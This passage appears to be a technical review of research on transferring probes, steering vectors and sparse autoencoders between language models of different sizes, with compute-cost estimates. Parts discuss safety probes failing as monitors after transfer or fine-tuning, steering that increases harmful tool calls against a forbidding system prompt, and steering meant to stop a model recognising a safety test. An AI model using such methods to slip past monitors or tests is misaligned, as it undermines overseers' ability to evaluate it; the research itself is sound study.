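|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 68.2 | 86.5 | 94.8 |
| 8B | 51.2 | 87.3 | 95.3 |
| 70B | 50.5 | 76.0 | 96.0 |

On the 70B model, the probe trained on the 1B model almost matched the 70B model's own probe, which scored 96.0%. It scored only 68.2% on the 1B model, and anyone who judged it by that result would probably have discarded it. Probes trained on the 8B and 70B models scored close to chance on the 1B model. Bakker and Louizos suggest that larger models may make finer distinctions that the 1B model lacks or represents differently.

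How well a probe transfers seems to depend heavily on the target model's own ability. Across the 36 combinations of target model and trivia dataset in the main experiment, the rank correlation between the target's accuracy and the average AUROC of the transferred probes was 0.976. Transfer failed most clearly for Llama 3.2 3B on two-option TruthfulQA questions. The model answered only 55.8% of them correctly, and the probes from the other five models averaged 46.4% on it. Its native probe still worked well, so its activations did contain information about the correct option.

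A possible explanation is that the transferred probes mostly detect which option the model is about to choose. That choice is a good guide to the correct option when the model is usually right, but nearly useless when it is right about half the time. This would also explain why a probe from a weak 1B model can do so well on a 70B model. Such a probe would be a poor monitor for mistakes because it would tend to favour the wrong option whenever the model does. Testing the probes only on questions the target model gets wrong would show whether this explanation is correct.

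The mathematics task doesn't have this problem, because its label is whether the model's own solution is correct. The AUROC of 78.0% after transfer is therefore better evidence that an error probe trained on one model can work on another, but the models in that test were all of moderate size.

### Failures on new model families

Bakker and Louizos also applied the selected probes to models from families not used in training or selection. Each cell of the table gives the transferred probe's AUROC, followed by that of a native anchored probe. OLMo 3 and Gemma 3 have no entry for mathematics because they were among the source models for that task.

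| Task | OLMo 3 7B | Gemma 3 12B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia: the correct option | 90.2 / 92.6 | 93.6 / 95.5 | 94.4 / 95.9 |
| Safety: BeaverTails | 79.2 / 95.1 | 63.0 / 85.6 | 57.5 / 85.2 |
| Safety: Toxic-chat | 87.6 / 89.6 | 72.6 / 86.9 | 66.9 / 73.1 |
| Mathematics | | | 52.4 / 78.7 |

The trivia probes transferred well to all three models. On mathematics, the transferred probe performed close to chance on GPT-OSS-20B, although a probe trained on that model reached 78.7%. GPT-OSS-20B therefore encoded the information, but the transferred probe did not detect it.

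GPT-OSS differs from the source models in several ways, and the experiment can't separate their effects. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parameters, and Bakker and Louizos mention this as a possible cause. They also ran it at medium reasoning effort, so its first 128 tokens may have been a different kind of text from the opening of an ordinary solution.

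The BeaverTails results are very uncertain because only 1.0–4.8% of these models' replies were unsafe, or about two to ten replies in a test set of 200. For GPT-OSS, the standard error was 12.6 points.

Bakker and Louizos looked for a way to predict such failures without labels but didn't find a reliable one. They measured how similarly two models arrange the safety anchors, but this similarity had a correlation of only 0.15 with the AUROC of the transferred probes, and the confidence interval included zero. The target's accuracy on trivia was a much better predictor, but measuring it requires the correct answers to the target's questions.

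### Larger losses at a fixed false alarm rate

The transferred probes would work less well as monitors than their AUROC suggests. Bakker and Louizos also measured recall, the share of positive examples a probe flags, with the threshold set so that the probe wrongly flags 10% of negative examples.

| Task | Native ordinary probe | Native anchored probe | Transferred, average source | Transferred, selected source |
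|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety: BeaverTails | 86.0% | 82.0% | 55.4% | 63.5% |
| Safety: Toxic-chat | 68.6% | 65.9% | 47.7% | 53.0% |

On Toxic-chat, the selected transferred probe's AUROC was only 3.9 points below that of the native anchored probe, but its recall was 12.9 points lower. About a tenth of the replies in this dataset are unsafe, so among 1,000 replies, the native probe would catch about 66 of the 100 unsafe ones and the transferred probe about 53. Each would also wrongly flag 90 safe replies. On two-option TruthfulQA questions, the selected transferred probe's recall was only 34.0%.

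A monitor could perform even worse in deployment. The researchers set the threshold for computing recall with labelled test examples from the target model. A developer without such labels might reuse the source model's threshold, which could produce many more or many fewer false alarms on the target.

Another of their experiments suggests that the typical size of the angles differs between models. Probes with a hidden layer averaged AUROCs of 57.7% and 62.9% on the two safety datasets when they scaled the angles using statistics from the source model, and 76.5% and 78.0% when they used statistics from the target model's anchors. In a similar check, the AUROC of linear probes changed by only about one point, though AUROC would not reflect a uniform shift in their scores.

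### Probe quality in small and large models

The Llama results show that a probe can work much better on a large model than on a small one. For other properties, the opposite happens. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, compared 26 models by how well a probe could detect tokens that the model predicts badly. The measure leaves out whatever the model's own confidence already reveals:

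1. Compute the model's loss on every token, and predict that loss from the highest next-token probability and the length of the activation.
2. Train a linear probe to recognize tokens whose loss is higher than predicted.
3. Compute the rank correlation between the probe's score and the loss, controlling for the same two quantities.

A result of 0 means the probe adds nothing to the model's confidence. Carmichael treats values up to 0.15 as a loss of the signal.

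| Family | Correlation, from the smallest model to the largest |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 1B: 0.286, 3B: 0.091, 8B: 0.093 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5B: 0.215, 1.5B: 0.275, 3B: 0.263, 7B: 0.255, 14B: 0.214, 32B: 0.237 |
| Pythia | 70M: 0.301, 160M: 0.382, 410M: 0.105, 1B: 0.246, 1.4B: 0.106, 2.8B: 0.208, 6.9B: 0.240, 12B: 0.238 |

In Qwen2.5, a small model would have been a good guide to the larger ones. In Llama 3, a developer who started with the 1B model would have expected a signal that is mostly missing from the 3B and 8B models. Probes with a hidden layer didn't recover it in the 3B model, and no layer of the 3B or 8B model gave a good result. In Pythia, the signal disappears at 410M, returns at 1B, disappears again at 1.4B and returns at 2.8B, so testing two neighbouring sizes wouldn't reveal the pattern.

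Carmichael attributes the losses in Pythia to architecture, since the 410M and 1.4B models are the only ones with 24 layers and 16 attention heads. The statistical test for this is weak. It compares the gap between these two models and the other six with the corresponding gap for every other pair, and only 1 of the 28 possible pairs gives a gap this large. But the pair with the two lowest values always gives the largest gap, whatever the cause. A fairer measure is the chance that the two lowest values would belong to models with the same numbers of layers and heads. Two of the 28 pairs match in this way, so the chance is about 7%.

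Other results also suggest that a model's design or training matters. A second 1.4B model, trained on a deduplicated version of the data, also had little signal, with a correlation of 0.100. The original 1.4B model had a correlation of 0.314 early in training, but this fell later even as the model's predictions improved. Architecture alone can't explain the differences between families, because Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B have the same width and the same numbers of layers and heads, but correlations of 0.313 and 0.093.

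Some kinds of probe can still work on a model with a low value. Bakker and Louizos trained successful probes for trivia, safety and mathematics on models including Llama 3.1 8B. The practical benefit of the signal is modest. When Carmichael flagged 10% of tokens in GPT-2, 10.8% of the errors were caught by the probe but not by confidence, compared with 8.1% for a random ranking.

However, adjusting for confidence matters when comparing models. Across 14 models, the adjustment removed an average of 60% of the probe's raw correlation with the loss. The probe can therefore have similar raw scores on two models but add information beyond the model's confidence in only one. To judge whether a probe is worth transferring, a developer should compare it with each model's confidence.

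### Probes after a model update

Even updating a model can change it enough to cause problems for probes trained on the earlier version. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B, then applied them unchanged after 12 kinds of update. Some updates only quantized the model, storing its numbers with less precision. Others fine-tuned it with LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights, or with QLoRA, which does the same on a quantized model. Duan tested four kinds of probe at six layers, with five training samples for each.

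| Update | Probes whose AUROC fell by at least 5 points | Probes whose AUROC fell below 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The LoRA figures come from only three fine-tuned versions of each model, so they are a rough guide to what other fine-tuning would do. The effect also varied with what the probe was meant to detect. The AUROC fell by at least 5 points for 57% of the probes for personal information, 36% of those for harmful requests and 8% of those that separate dangerous requests from harmless ones that sound dangerous.

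Probes retrained on the new activations recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC, so the updated models usually still contained the information. Duan also repaired the old probes without labels by running the same prompts through both versions of the model and fitting a map from the new activations back to the old ones, much as Chen and colleagues mapped a larger model down to a smaller one. Of 216 test cases, 111 needed repair, and the map repaired all of them by the lenient standard of recovering at least half of the lost AUROC. Typical recovery was much higher. The probes for personal information had lost 13 to 15 points and returned to about their original level.

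Bakker and Louizos repeated part of this test with anchored probes on two Qwen2.5 models, using the dangerous requests and their harmless lookalikes. After the models were fine-tuned on refusals, ordinary probes lost 8.0–9.8 points in the 3B model and 4.8–8.1 in the 7B model. Anchored probes that joined six layers lost 3.3–4.2 points in the 3B model and 0.1–1.2 in the 7B model. The anchors may not explain the smaller losses, because anchored probes on single layers did worse than ordinary ones in the 7B model. Testing an ordinary probe on the same six joined layers would show whether joining them was enough to reduce the losses.

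These losses are also larger than Duan's results suggest, since this kind of probe was the most stable of the four in that study. The difference probably comes from the fine-tuning, so a probe that still works after one update may not work after the next.

Duan tested whether the damage is predictable by using results from one of the two models to rank the expected losses in the other. The two models differ in family as well as size. A simple table of average losses, by kind of update, layer and property, gave a rank correlation of 0.64 with the actual losses, averaged over both directions. A small model can therefore help a developer decide which probes to check first after an update, but the developer still has to measure the size of each loss on the updated model itself.

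## What the small model saves and what still has to be paid for

Working on a small model first saves computation only if the trials avoided on the target would have taken more than everything the transfer adds. Suppose a search takes N trials of t tokens each, and that processing one token takes c_S operations in the source model and c_T in the target. Searching directly on the target takes

direct = N · t · c_T

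Using the source as a proxy takes

proxy = N · t · c_S + M · (c_S + c_T) + n · t · c_T

The first term is the compute for the same search on the small model. The second is the compute for running M tokens of text through both models to fit the map, and the third is for n final trials on the target. Computing the map's coefficients adds little. For Gemma 2 2B and 9B, one training step for the map takes about 50 million operations per token, while running both models on that token takes about 22 billion.

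### A worked example

A transformer needs about two operations per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. The illustrative figures below assume an 8B source model and a 70B target model, 100 trials of one million tokens each, a map fitted on 10 million tokens, and 10 final trials.

| Route | Step | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 100 trials on the 70B model | 14.0 × 10¹⁸ |
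| Proxy | 100 trials on the 8B model | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ |
| Proxy | Both models on the map's text | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ |
| Proxy | 10 trials on the 70B model | 1.4 × 10¹⁸ |
| Proxy | Total | 4.6 × 10¹⁸ |

The proxy saves two thirds of the computation. A smaller source model could raise the saving to at most 80%, because the target still has to process 20 million tokens. With the other figures unchanged, using the proxy takes as much computation as searching directly on the target at about 24 trials, and more if there are fewer trials.

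The next table keeps the same numbers of trials and tokens but uses model pairs from the experiments by Vitenko and by Bonás and colleagues.

| Source and target | Saving |
|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7B to 235B-A22B | 72% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B to 70B | 67% |
| Qwen3, 1.7B to 8B | 57% |
| Qwen3.5, 9B to 27B | 43% |
| Qwen3, 1.7B to 30B-A3B | 18% |
| Ministral 3, 8B to 14B | 17% |

Running the small source model instead of the 30B model saves little computation per token, because the 30B model uses only 3 billion parameters for each token, less than twice as many as the source. But all 30 billion have to fit in memory, so the small model may run on much cheaper hardware.

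Ten final trials is an optimistic assumption. Bonás and colleagues tuned the strength on each target with slightly more responses per direction than they had used on the source. If the developer in the example repeated all 100 trials on the 70B model, using the proxy would take 23% more computation than a direct search.

Grading also reduces the saving, because the small model's answers take as long to grade as the large model's. If grading a trial costs as much as running it on the 70B model, the saving falls from 67% to 29%. But a developer can reuse a map for other behaviours at the same pair of layers. If ten searches share one map, the saving per search rises from 67% to 77%.

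### When it is cheaper to work on the target

Many steering vectors take so little work to build that it makes no sense to transfer them just to save effort. At 50 tokens each, the 256 prompts that Bello and colleagues used for their refusal vector come to about 13,000 tokens, compared with ten million to train their map. They had also tried various layers and strengths on the target before training the map. This was reasonable for finding out whether such a map exists, but their experiment doesn't show that transfer saves work.

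A native vector also doesn't need many examples. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built steering interventions for Gemma 2 9B using between 6 and 144 labelled responses per concept. The difference-of-averages method kept a relatively large part of its effect with only a few responses.

When the labels describe the text itself, training a probe directly on the target model can take less work than transferring one from a small model. For example, a developer with 10,000 labelled comments of 100 tokens each can train a probe by running a million tokens through the target, while fitting a map between the models takes ten million. Bakker and Louizos transferred a probe that detects correct answers from a 1B to a 70B model, and its labels came with the dataset. Transfer is more useful when the labelled texts are no longer available or the labels describe a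 model's own behaviour.

Long sweeps are also good candidates for running on a small model first. Yang and colleagues tested most methods at 14 strengths on 500 concepts, with ten responses each, for a total of 70,000 responses per method and model. GPT-4o-mini scored every response three times. They also tested mathematics, knowledge and safety. A developer who can rule out most methods and strengths on a 2B model avoids much of this work on a larger one, although the grading costs the same for both.

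### The price of a sparse autoencoder

Using a small model saves more when the tool itself has to be trained. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), training 30 SAEs on two GPUs took about 17 hours for Gemma 2 2B and 60 hours for the 9B model. Peak memory rose from 20 to 70 gigabytes.

Complete collections, with SAEs for every layer, require far more computing resources. For its first collection, Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind (2024) used about 15% as much computation as it had used to train Gemma 2 9B, not counting the computation used to produce some of that model's training data. It also stored about 20 pebibytes of activations. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), which covers five Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters, required storing about 110 petabytes of data and training over a trillion parameters.

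### How an SAE moves to a larger model

Chen and colleagues place the small model's SAE between their downward and upward maps, then multiply the maps into the SAE's weights, so the new SAE needs no extra step at run time.

For an activation h, the original SAE's feature strengths f and reconstruction ĥ are

f = σ(W_e h + b_e)

ĥ = W_d f + b_d

Here σ sets weak features to zero. With the downward map B h_T + q and the upward map A h_S + p, the transferred SAE is

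f = σ((W_e B) h_T + W_e q + b_e)

ĥ_T = (A W_d) f + A b_d + p

The new SAE is an ordinary SAE for the large model, with the same number of features in the same order as the old one. Feature 500 in the new SAE comes from feature 500 in the old one, so a developer can start from the old feature's label, though the label needs checking. Unlike a steering vector, the SAE needs the maps' offsets, because it reads and rebuilds whole activations.

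The method doesn't suit every published SAE. Chen and colleagues trained their own SAEs for GPT-2 because the existing ones normalize each activation first, and they had fitted their maps to unnormalized activations.

Without further training, the transferred SAEs work poorly. In the table, "added loss" is the increase in next-token loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation. The last column gives the increase in the large model's loss when its activations pass through the maps to the small model's activation space and back, with no SAE in between.

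| Models | Unexplained variation: source, target | Added loss: source, target | Added loss from maps alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 70M to 160M | 17%, 52% | 0.36, 2.16 | 0.15 |
| GPT-2, small to medium | 11%, 39% | 0.08, 0.96 | 0.04 |
| Gemma 2, 2B to 9B | 21%, 42% | 0.50, 0.85 | 0.30 |

The last column suggests that the small model's missing dimensions explain only a small part of the damage in the two smaller pairs. In Pythia, passing through the maps alone adds 0.15 to the loss, while the transferred SAE adds 2.16, so most of the increase must come from the SAE itself. It may be worse at rebuilding mapped activations than the ones it was trained on, or the upward map may enlarge its errors. The missing dimensions probably matter more for Gemma, where the maps alone add 0.30.

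### Training from a transferred start

A poor SAE can still be a good starting point for training. Chen and colleagues continued training the transferred SAE on Pythia 160M's activations and compared it with one trained from random weights. The transferred SAE needed 30–50% fewer operations to reach about 90% explained variance, counting those used to fit the maps. The paper's abstract reports only the 50% figure. The transferred features also rotated less during training than randomly initialized ones, which suggests that many started close to the directions they needed.

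The maps are a small part of the total. For SAEs with about 32,000 features, Chen and colleagues estimate these costs for full training runs:

| Component | Operations |
|---|---|
| SAE for Pythia 70M | 8.2 × 10¹⁶ |
| SAE for Pythia 160M | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ |
| Both maps | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ |

The SAE figures look too low for the stated 4 billion training tokens, because multiplying that many tokens by the larger SAE's encoder weights just once would take 2 × 10¹⁷ operations. Correcting the figures would reduce the maps' share, which is now about 1%.

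The reported saving assumes that the small model's SAE already exists. Based on the table's figures, a developer who trained that SAE only as a starting point would spend roughly 20–40% more than if they trained the large model's SAE from scratch. A developer who wants SAEs for both models would save about 18–30% of the combined cost.

A wider size gap between the models would help. Training SAEs takes 60 hours for Gemma 2 9B and 17 hours for Gemma 2 2B. If the 30–50% saving also applied to this pair, which nobody has tested, the 9B model's SAEs would take 30–42 hours. Even if the 2B model's SAEs were trained just for this purpose, the total would be 47–59 hours before fitting the maps, so the whole process could take roughly as long as training the 9B model's SAEs from scratch.

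Chen and colleagues found that for small SAEs, the maps took more compute than the better starting point saved. The compute needed for the maps depends on the widths of the two models, not on the number of features, so an SAE with 4,096 features has to recover the same fixed amount from a training run that uses about an eighth as much compute.

They also assume that the developer has already stored the activations, so their estimates omit the computation needed to run the models. This omission matters little for Pythia, but for an SAE with 16,384 features on layer 33 of Gemma 2 9B, training takes roughly 0.7 billion operations per token, while running the model up to that layer takes about 14 billion. A better start could still save computation on Gemma by reducing the number of tokens needed, unless the activations are already stored for other SAEs.

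The saving may also shrink in longer runs. Chen and colleagues fitted the curve L = K · C^(−β) to the reconstruction error L after C operations. The transferred SAE starts ahead, but its lead narrows as training continues because its error falls more slowly than that of the randomly initialized SAE (β was 0.14 against 0.16 for Pythia, and 0.10 against 0.15 for GPT-2). The fits are rough and leave out the error that no amount of training removes, so we can't use them to estimate when the lead would disappear.

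The transferred SAEs also had more dead features, which never activate, because they inherited those of the original. A standard extra training term might fix this, but the researchers had switched it off to keep the operation counts simple.

The largest model in these training experiments was GPT-2 medium, with a few hundred million parameters. For Gemma, Chen and colleagues tested the SAE only without further training. It left less variation unexplained than the Pythia SAE did at the start of training, which is encouraging, but it is unknown how much training it would save.

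Starting from an existing SAE does work in much larger models when the two models are the same size. In the *Gemma Scope 2* technical paper, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) report that they sped up training by starting each chat model's SAEs from those of the corresponding base model. They didn't need a map between the two models, because a chat model has the same width as its base model and begins with its weights. For the base models, they started the single-layer SAEs from random weights at all five sizes, so they didn't reuse these SAEs across sizes even though they were training SAEs for the whole family.

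### One set of tools for several models

Developers can also spread the training work across many models by training a tool once and connecting each model to it. Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, trained a shared space of 3,072 dimensions for four models from different developers, with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters. Each model has its own linear adapters into and out of this space, and all the models share a set of small networks. To add a model, the developer fits only its adapters, using unlabelled text, and keeps everything else frozen. Ten models need ten pairs of adapters, whereas direct maps between models would require one pair for each of the 45 pairings.

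Adding OLMo 2 7B took few examples. The test was whether an activation from one model could be used to identify the activation for the same text among 3,600 from another model. This succeeded 88–90% of the time after training on 3,000 matched text positions, and 99.6% of the time after training on 10,000. Each training document supplied about 12 positions, so fewer than a thousand short documents could be enough.

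The shared tools also worked on OLMo without retraining:

- **Probes:** Nine probes trained on the first four models had an average AUROC of 95.9% on OLMo, compared with 96.6% on the models they came from.
- **SAE:** For the same text, OLMo and another model typically shared about 24 of their 32 active features, as many as any two of the original models did.
- **Written explanations:** A translation tool built for Qwen2.5 7B described OLMo's activations well enough for a classifier to identify which of nine datasets the text belonged to 84.9% of the time. For Qwen2.5's own activations, the figure was 95.3%.

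Some of these tests are easy. The toxicity probe had to separate toxic comments from news articles, which differ in much more than toxicity. On social bias, where both classes came from the same dataset, the AUROC was 85.3% on OLMo and at least 95.6% on the original models. Naming the type of text is also easier than predicting when a larger model will express doubt. Vitenko needed the tool trained on Qwen3-1.7B to help with that prediction, but it gave little information.

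To decide which models could join, Kim and colleagues fitted a simple map from each candidate to Llama 3.2 3B and kept only those that passed a matching test. Candidates scored either at least 90% or at most 5%, so a developer can find out early, without labels, whether a model is suitable. Ten more models, with up to 14.8 billion parameters, passed the matching test after joining, but Kim and colleagues report no probe or SAE results for them.

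### A prompt needs no transfer

For steering, a developer can often skip both the small model and the map by prompting the large model instead. Yang and colleagues compared prompting with activation steering on the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They tested 23 methods for making responses express a given concept, including prompts, fine-tuning and many kinds of steering. GPT-4o-mini scored how clearly the responses expressed the concept, from 0 to 2. Eleven other measures tracked side effects, such as less fluent text, wrong answers and unsafe responses.

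On both models, any steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than a prompt written by another language model also caused more side effects on average. The steering methods had the advantage of up to 14 strength settings, while the prompt had only one.

The table shows results for the 2B model on 50 concepts. Each change is on a scale of 0 to 2, and the last column shows the share of the overall improvement that remained when requests were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish instead of English.

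| Method | Gain in concept score | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Kept in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 100% |
| Fixed one-sentence prompt | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 98% |
| A-PSR (trained steering at every layer) | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 92% |
| Difference of averages | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 46% |

The difference-of-averages vector, the kind researchers most often transfer, had about a third of the prompt's effect and did more damage. A-PSR had a stronger effect than the prompt, but its responses were less relevant to the request. A-PSR intervenes at every layer and adjusts its strength to each activation, so transferring it would take more than one map and one direction.

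The ranking depends somewhat on which side effects matter. Yang and colleagues recalculated the average with a million random weightings. In more than 99.8% of cases, no method beat the prompt on both effect and side effects, but that share fell to 89% for the 2B model and 92% for the 9B model when a few measures received most of the weight. They also steered both models at layer 20, which is 77% of the way through the 2B model but only 48% of the way through the 9B model. Searching for the best layer might have improved the steering results.

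Expressing a concept also suits prompts, because the model only has to follow an instruction. Prompts are less suitable when the developer wants to change how a model behaves in spite of its instructions, as Bonás and colleagues did when they increased harmful tool calls under a system prompt that forbade them. Prompts also can't replace a probe or an SAE.

A steering vector avoids almost all of the computation that a prompt adds to each request. A 50-token instruction adds about 7 × 10¹² operations per request to a 70B model. After about 650,000 requests, these would equal the total operations used by the proxy route in the worked example. The developer can avoid most of them by processing the instruction once and storing the result for later requests.

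## Larger models that respond differently to the same intervention

Even with a perfect map, a transfer can fail because the larger model responds differently to steering. In most of the experiments below, the researchers built a separate vector from each model's own activations, without a map, and compared how strongly the models responded. Some found a weaker effect in larger models and others a stronger one. Part of the disagreement may come from how they set the steering strength.

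### A weaker effect in larger Llama 2 models

In *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, Ali, Xu and colleagues steered Llama 2 chat models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters towards or away from refusal. Each test question contained a harmful request, such as help with stealing money, and two answers, one of them a refusal. They built a refusal vector for every layer, added or subtracted it at one layer at a time, and recorded how much the refusal rate changed. The effect was largest about 40% of the way up the layers.

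This peak effect was smaller in the larger models. With y as the peak effect and x as the number of parameters in billions, they fitted the curve

y = 0.081 + 2.4 · e^(−0.42x)

The curve gives 0.21 for the 7B model, 0.09 for the 13B model and 0.08 for the 70B model. Nearly all of the decline occurs between the 7B and 13B models. The curve has three adjustable constants and only three data points, so a close fit can't show whether the decline is exponential. The curve levels off above zero, but only the 70B data point indicates at what value.

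Ali and colleagues suspect that larger models "drown out" a steering vector because they do more computation after it is added. They compare the vector to a single thought, which matters less the longer a person goes on thinking. At 40% depth, 19 layers follow the vector in the 7B model and 48 in the 70B model. But the number of remaining layers can't be the whole explanation, because vectors added at later layers had less effect even though fewer layers followed them.

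Ali and colleagues didn't test their conjecture, and there are at least two other explanations. First, the larger models may have preferred the refusing answer more strongly to begin with. In all three models, subtracting the vector changed more answers than adding it, and the researchers suggest that safety training had already pushed the models close to the maximum rate of refusal. Second, the same procedure may have disturbed the larger models less, because the researchers set each vector's length relative to other steering vectors, not to the activations it was added to.

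### Trends that depend on the units

Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, show that the choice of steering strength can create an apparent trend with model size. They steered models towards concepts such as Paris with a vector equal to the average activation on sentences about the concept minus the average on neutral sentences. In one test on five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, they used raw vectors with the same multiplier and relative depth for every model, and measured the probability of the target word. The effect at first seemed to grow steadily with size. But the raw vector's length varied from 12% to 27% of the activation's length, with no clear relation to model size, so each model received a different intervention.

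They then scaled the vectors to the length of the activations and measured how much steering favoured the target over a control, such as Paris over Tokyo. A concept passed if its vector favoured the target, the control's vector had the opposite effect, and random vectors did neither. The table shows the share of concepts that passed.

| Layer and strength | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
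| Same relative values for all models | 50% | 88% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Chosen for each model on other concepts | 71% | 100% | 79% | 79% | 75% |

The two rows come from different sets of tests, so individual cells aren't directly comparable. But the second row shows no collapse of steering in larger models, whereas a researcher who had only the first row might conclude that steering fails in them. When Wu and colleagues measured the size of the effect instead of the pass rate, it changed by +0.31 per doubling of model size (95% confidence interval −0.11 to +0.73), which is consistent with a moderate increase but not with a steep decline.

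Steering also had a clear effect in all five of their models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. They don't estimate a trend from these models, which belong to different families and had a coarser search for layer and strength. They also didn't repeat the refusal experiment on Llama 2, so their results show only that an uncalibrated strength could have caused the decline there.

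Billa found that steering worked better in larger Pythia models. It worked for 5 of 23 concepts in the 160M model and 9 of 23 in the 6.9B model, and the average rise in the target word's probability grew from 0.011 to 0.037. The number of steerable concepts stopped growing at 2.8B parameters. This trend has the same weakness, because Billa did not scale the added difference of averages to each model's activations.

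Steering can also fail in a small model because the model can't do the task. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) tested whether a steering vector could make models call a different tool from the one a request required. Steering worked on every instruction-tuned model with at least 4 billion parameters and unevenly on smaller ones, though a larger model wasn't always better. Gemma 3 270M chose among 15 tools no better than chance even without steering, and the vectors had no useful effect on it. In Gemma 3 1B, steering raised the number of calls to the target tool from 7 to 66 out of 210. A developer who tried the method only on the 270M model would have wrongly rejected it.

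### Steering towards a false fact

The blog post *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* (2026) reports that larger Gemma 3 models were harder to steer. The author used Claude to run an experiment that steered the models toward a wrong answer to "What type of bird is a caracara?" (it is a falcon). The steering vector was the difference between a model's activations at the words "owl" and "hawk" in a sentence about the bird. At each steering strength, the experiment measured how often the answers contained "owl" and how well the steered model did on five simple Python problems.

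A strength was usable if the model gave the wrong answer but could still program. Larger models had a narrower range of usable strengths, and the largest had none, because they became incoherent before they called the bird an owl. Two more questions, tried on the three smallest models, used vectors that contrasted a wrong answer with the right one: Sydney with Canberra, and Venus with Mercury. The range again narrowed with size, although the planet question was easier than the other two.

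The experiment used only five programming problems, so a single extra failure lowers the score by 20 points. Each vector came from one pair of words, so it probably carried much that was unrelated to the intended answer. The experiment tested many strengths on every model, which makes a badly chosen strength a less likely explanation than in the Llama 2 experiment.

Readers raised several objections in the comments:

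- **The method is too simple.** Larger models may arrange their activations in more complex patterns, so that adding a straight vector produces activations the model would never normally have. Better vectors might avoid this.
- **The test is too narrow.** One reader recommended steering at more layers and asking more varied questions. The same reader had used a different method, based on the model's weights, on Gemma 3 models from 270M to 12B and had seen no clear limit with size.
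- **Google's training may be responsible.** Safety training for the open models might have made them resistant to simple steering. The author considers this unlikely, since Google releases Gemma partly for such research.

The author's explanation is that larger models recall facts through more redundant mechanisms spread over more layers, which a single vector has more trouble overriding. The author also suspects that a specific false fact is an unusually hard target, but still finds the difference between model sizes worrying. The post is mainly about steering that stops a model from recognising a safety test, which also means making it treat something false as true. The author concedes that a well-known fact may be harder to override than a guess about whether a conversation is a test.

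Some evidence suggests that how well steering works depends on the behaviour it targets. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours and had GPT-4.1 score the responses from 0 to 100. For personality traits, steering scored 90.8 and prompting 87.9. For imitating public figures such as Marie Curie, which requires specific knowledge, steering scored only 51.4 and prompting 89.1. However, steering beat prompting by more than 60 points at making the model hallucinate. It may therefore be easier to steer a model into saying false things in general than into saying one particular false thing. Bas and Novak tested steering on only one model, so their results don't show whether this difference grows with model size.

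### Recovery in the middle of an answer

A model can also respond to the vector at first and then undo its effect. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues asked five Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models for 38 explanations while using SAE features to steer them towards unrelated topics. In one example, Llama 3.3 70B was asked to explain how to calculate a probability while a feature for body positions was active. It began with standing, sitting and lying, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a much better explanation while still being steered. The researchers call this *endogenous steering resistance*.

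To detect recoveries, the researchers used another language model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, as a judge. The judge split each response into separate attempts wherever the model explicitly broke off and started again, then scored each attempt from 0 to 100 for how well it answered the question without drifting to the steered topic. A response counted as a recovery if the last attempt scored higher than the first. To make the models comparable, the researchers adjusted the steering strength for each feature so that first attempts averaged about 30 points.

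Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 7.4% of its responses and recovered in 3.8%. The four smaller models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, restarted in at most 1.2% and recovered in less than 1%. Each figure is based on more than 4,500 responses, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. None of 7,892 responses without steering contained a restart. The 70B model recovered at a similar rate, 3.6%, with steering vectors built from Wikipedia text instead of SAE features.

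Size may not be the reason for the difference, as only one model showed the effect. McKenzie and colleagues steered that model at 41% depth and the others at 48–62%, and the Llama and Gemma SAEs came from different developers. They say they can't separate size from architecture and training. A small model can learn to restart more often, as Llama 3.1 8B did when they fine-tuned it on artificial examples of self-correction, although the share of restarts that improved the answer stayed the same. The judge also missed any case where a model drifted back to the question without saying so.

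#### The 26 features

The researchers looked for SAE features in the 70B model that might contribute to restarts. They shuffled its unsteered answers to the 38 requests so that each answer followed the wrong request, and found 26 features whose activity differed between matched and mismatched pairs. Setting all 26 to zero during steering reduced restarts from 7.4% to 5.5%, a fall of about 25%, and recoveries from 3.8% to 2.8%. The first attempts were about as good as before.

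Switching off random features with similar activity didn't reduce recoveries. On 20 new requests, switching off the 26 features cut recoveries by 30–45%. The features seem to contribute to self-correction, but most recoveries still happened without them. About half were more active when the text was off-topic and half when it was on-topic, so McKenzie and colleagues don't describe them as a single mechanism for detecting mistakes.

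Reading off-topic text is evidently enough to make the model restart, so it doesn't need to detect the steering. When the researchers gave the unsteered model the opening of an off-topic response to continue, it restarted in 7.0–13.5% of cases, compared with 2–3% under steering. About 95% of its restarts improved the answer, compared with about half under steering. The vector therefore makes it harder for the model to recover.

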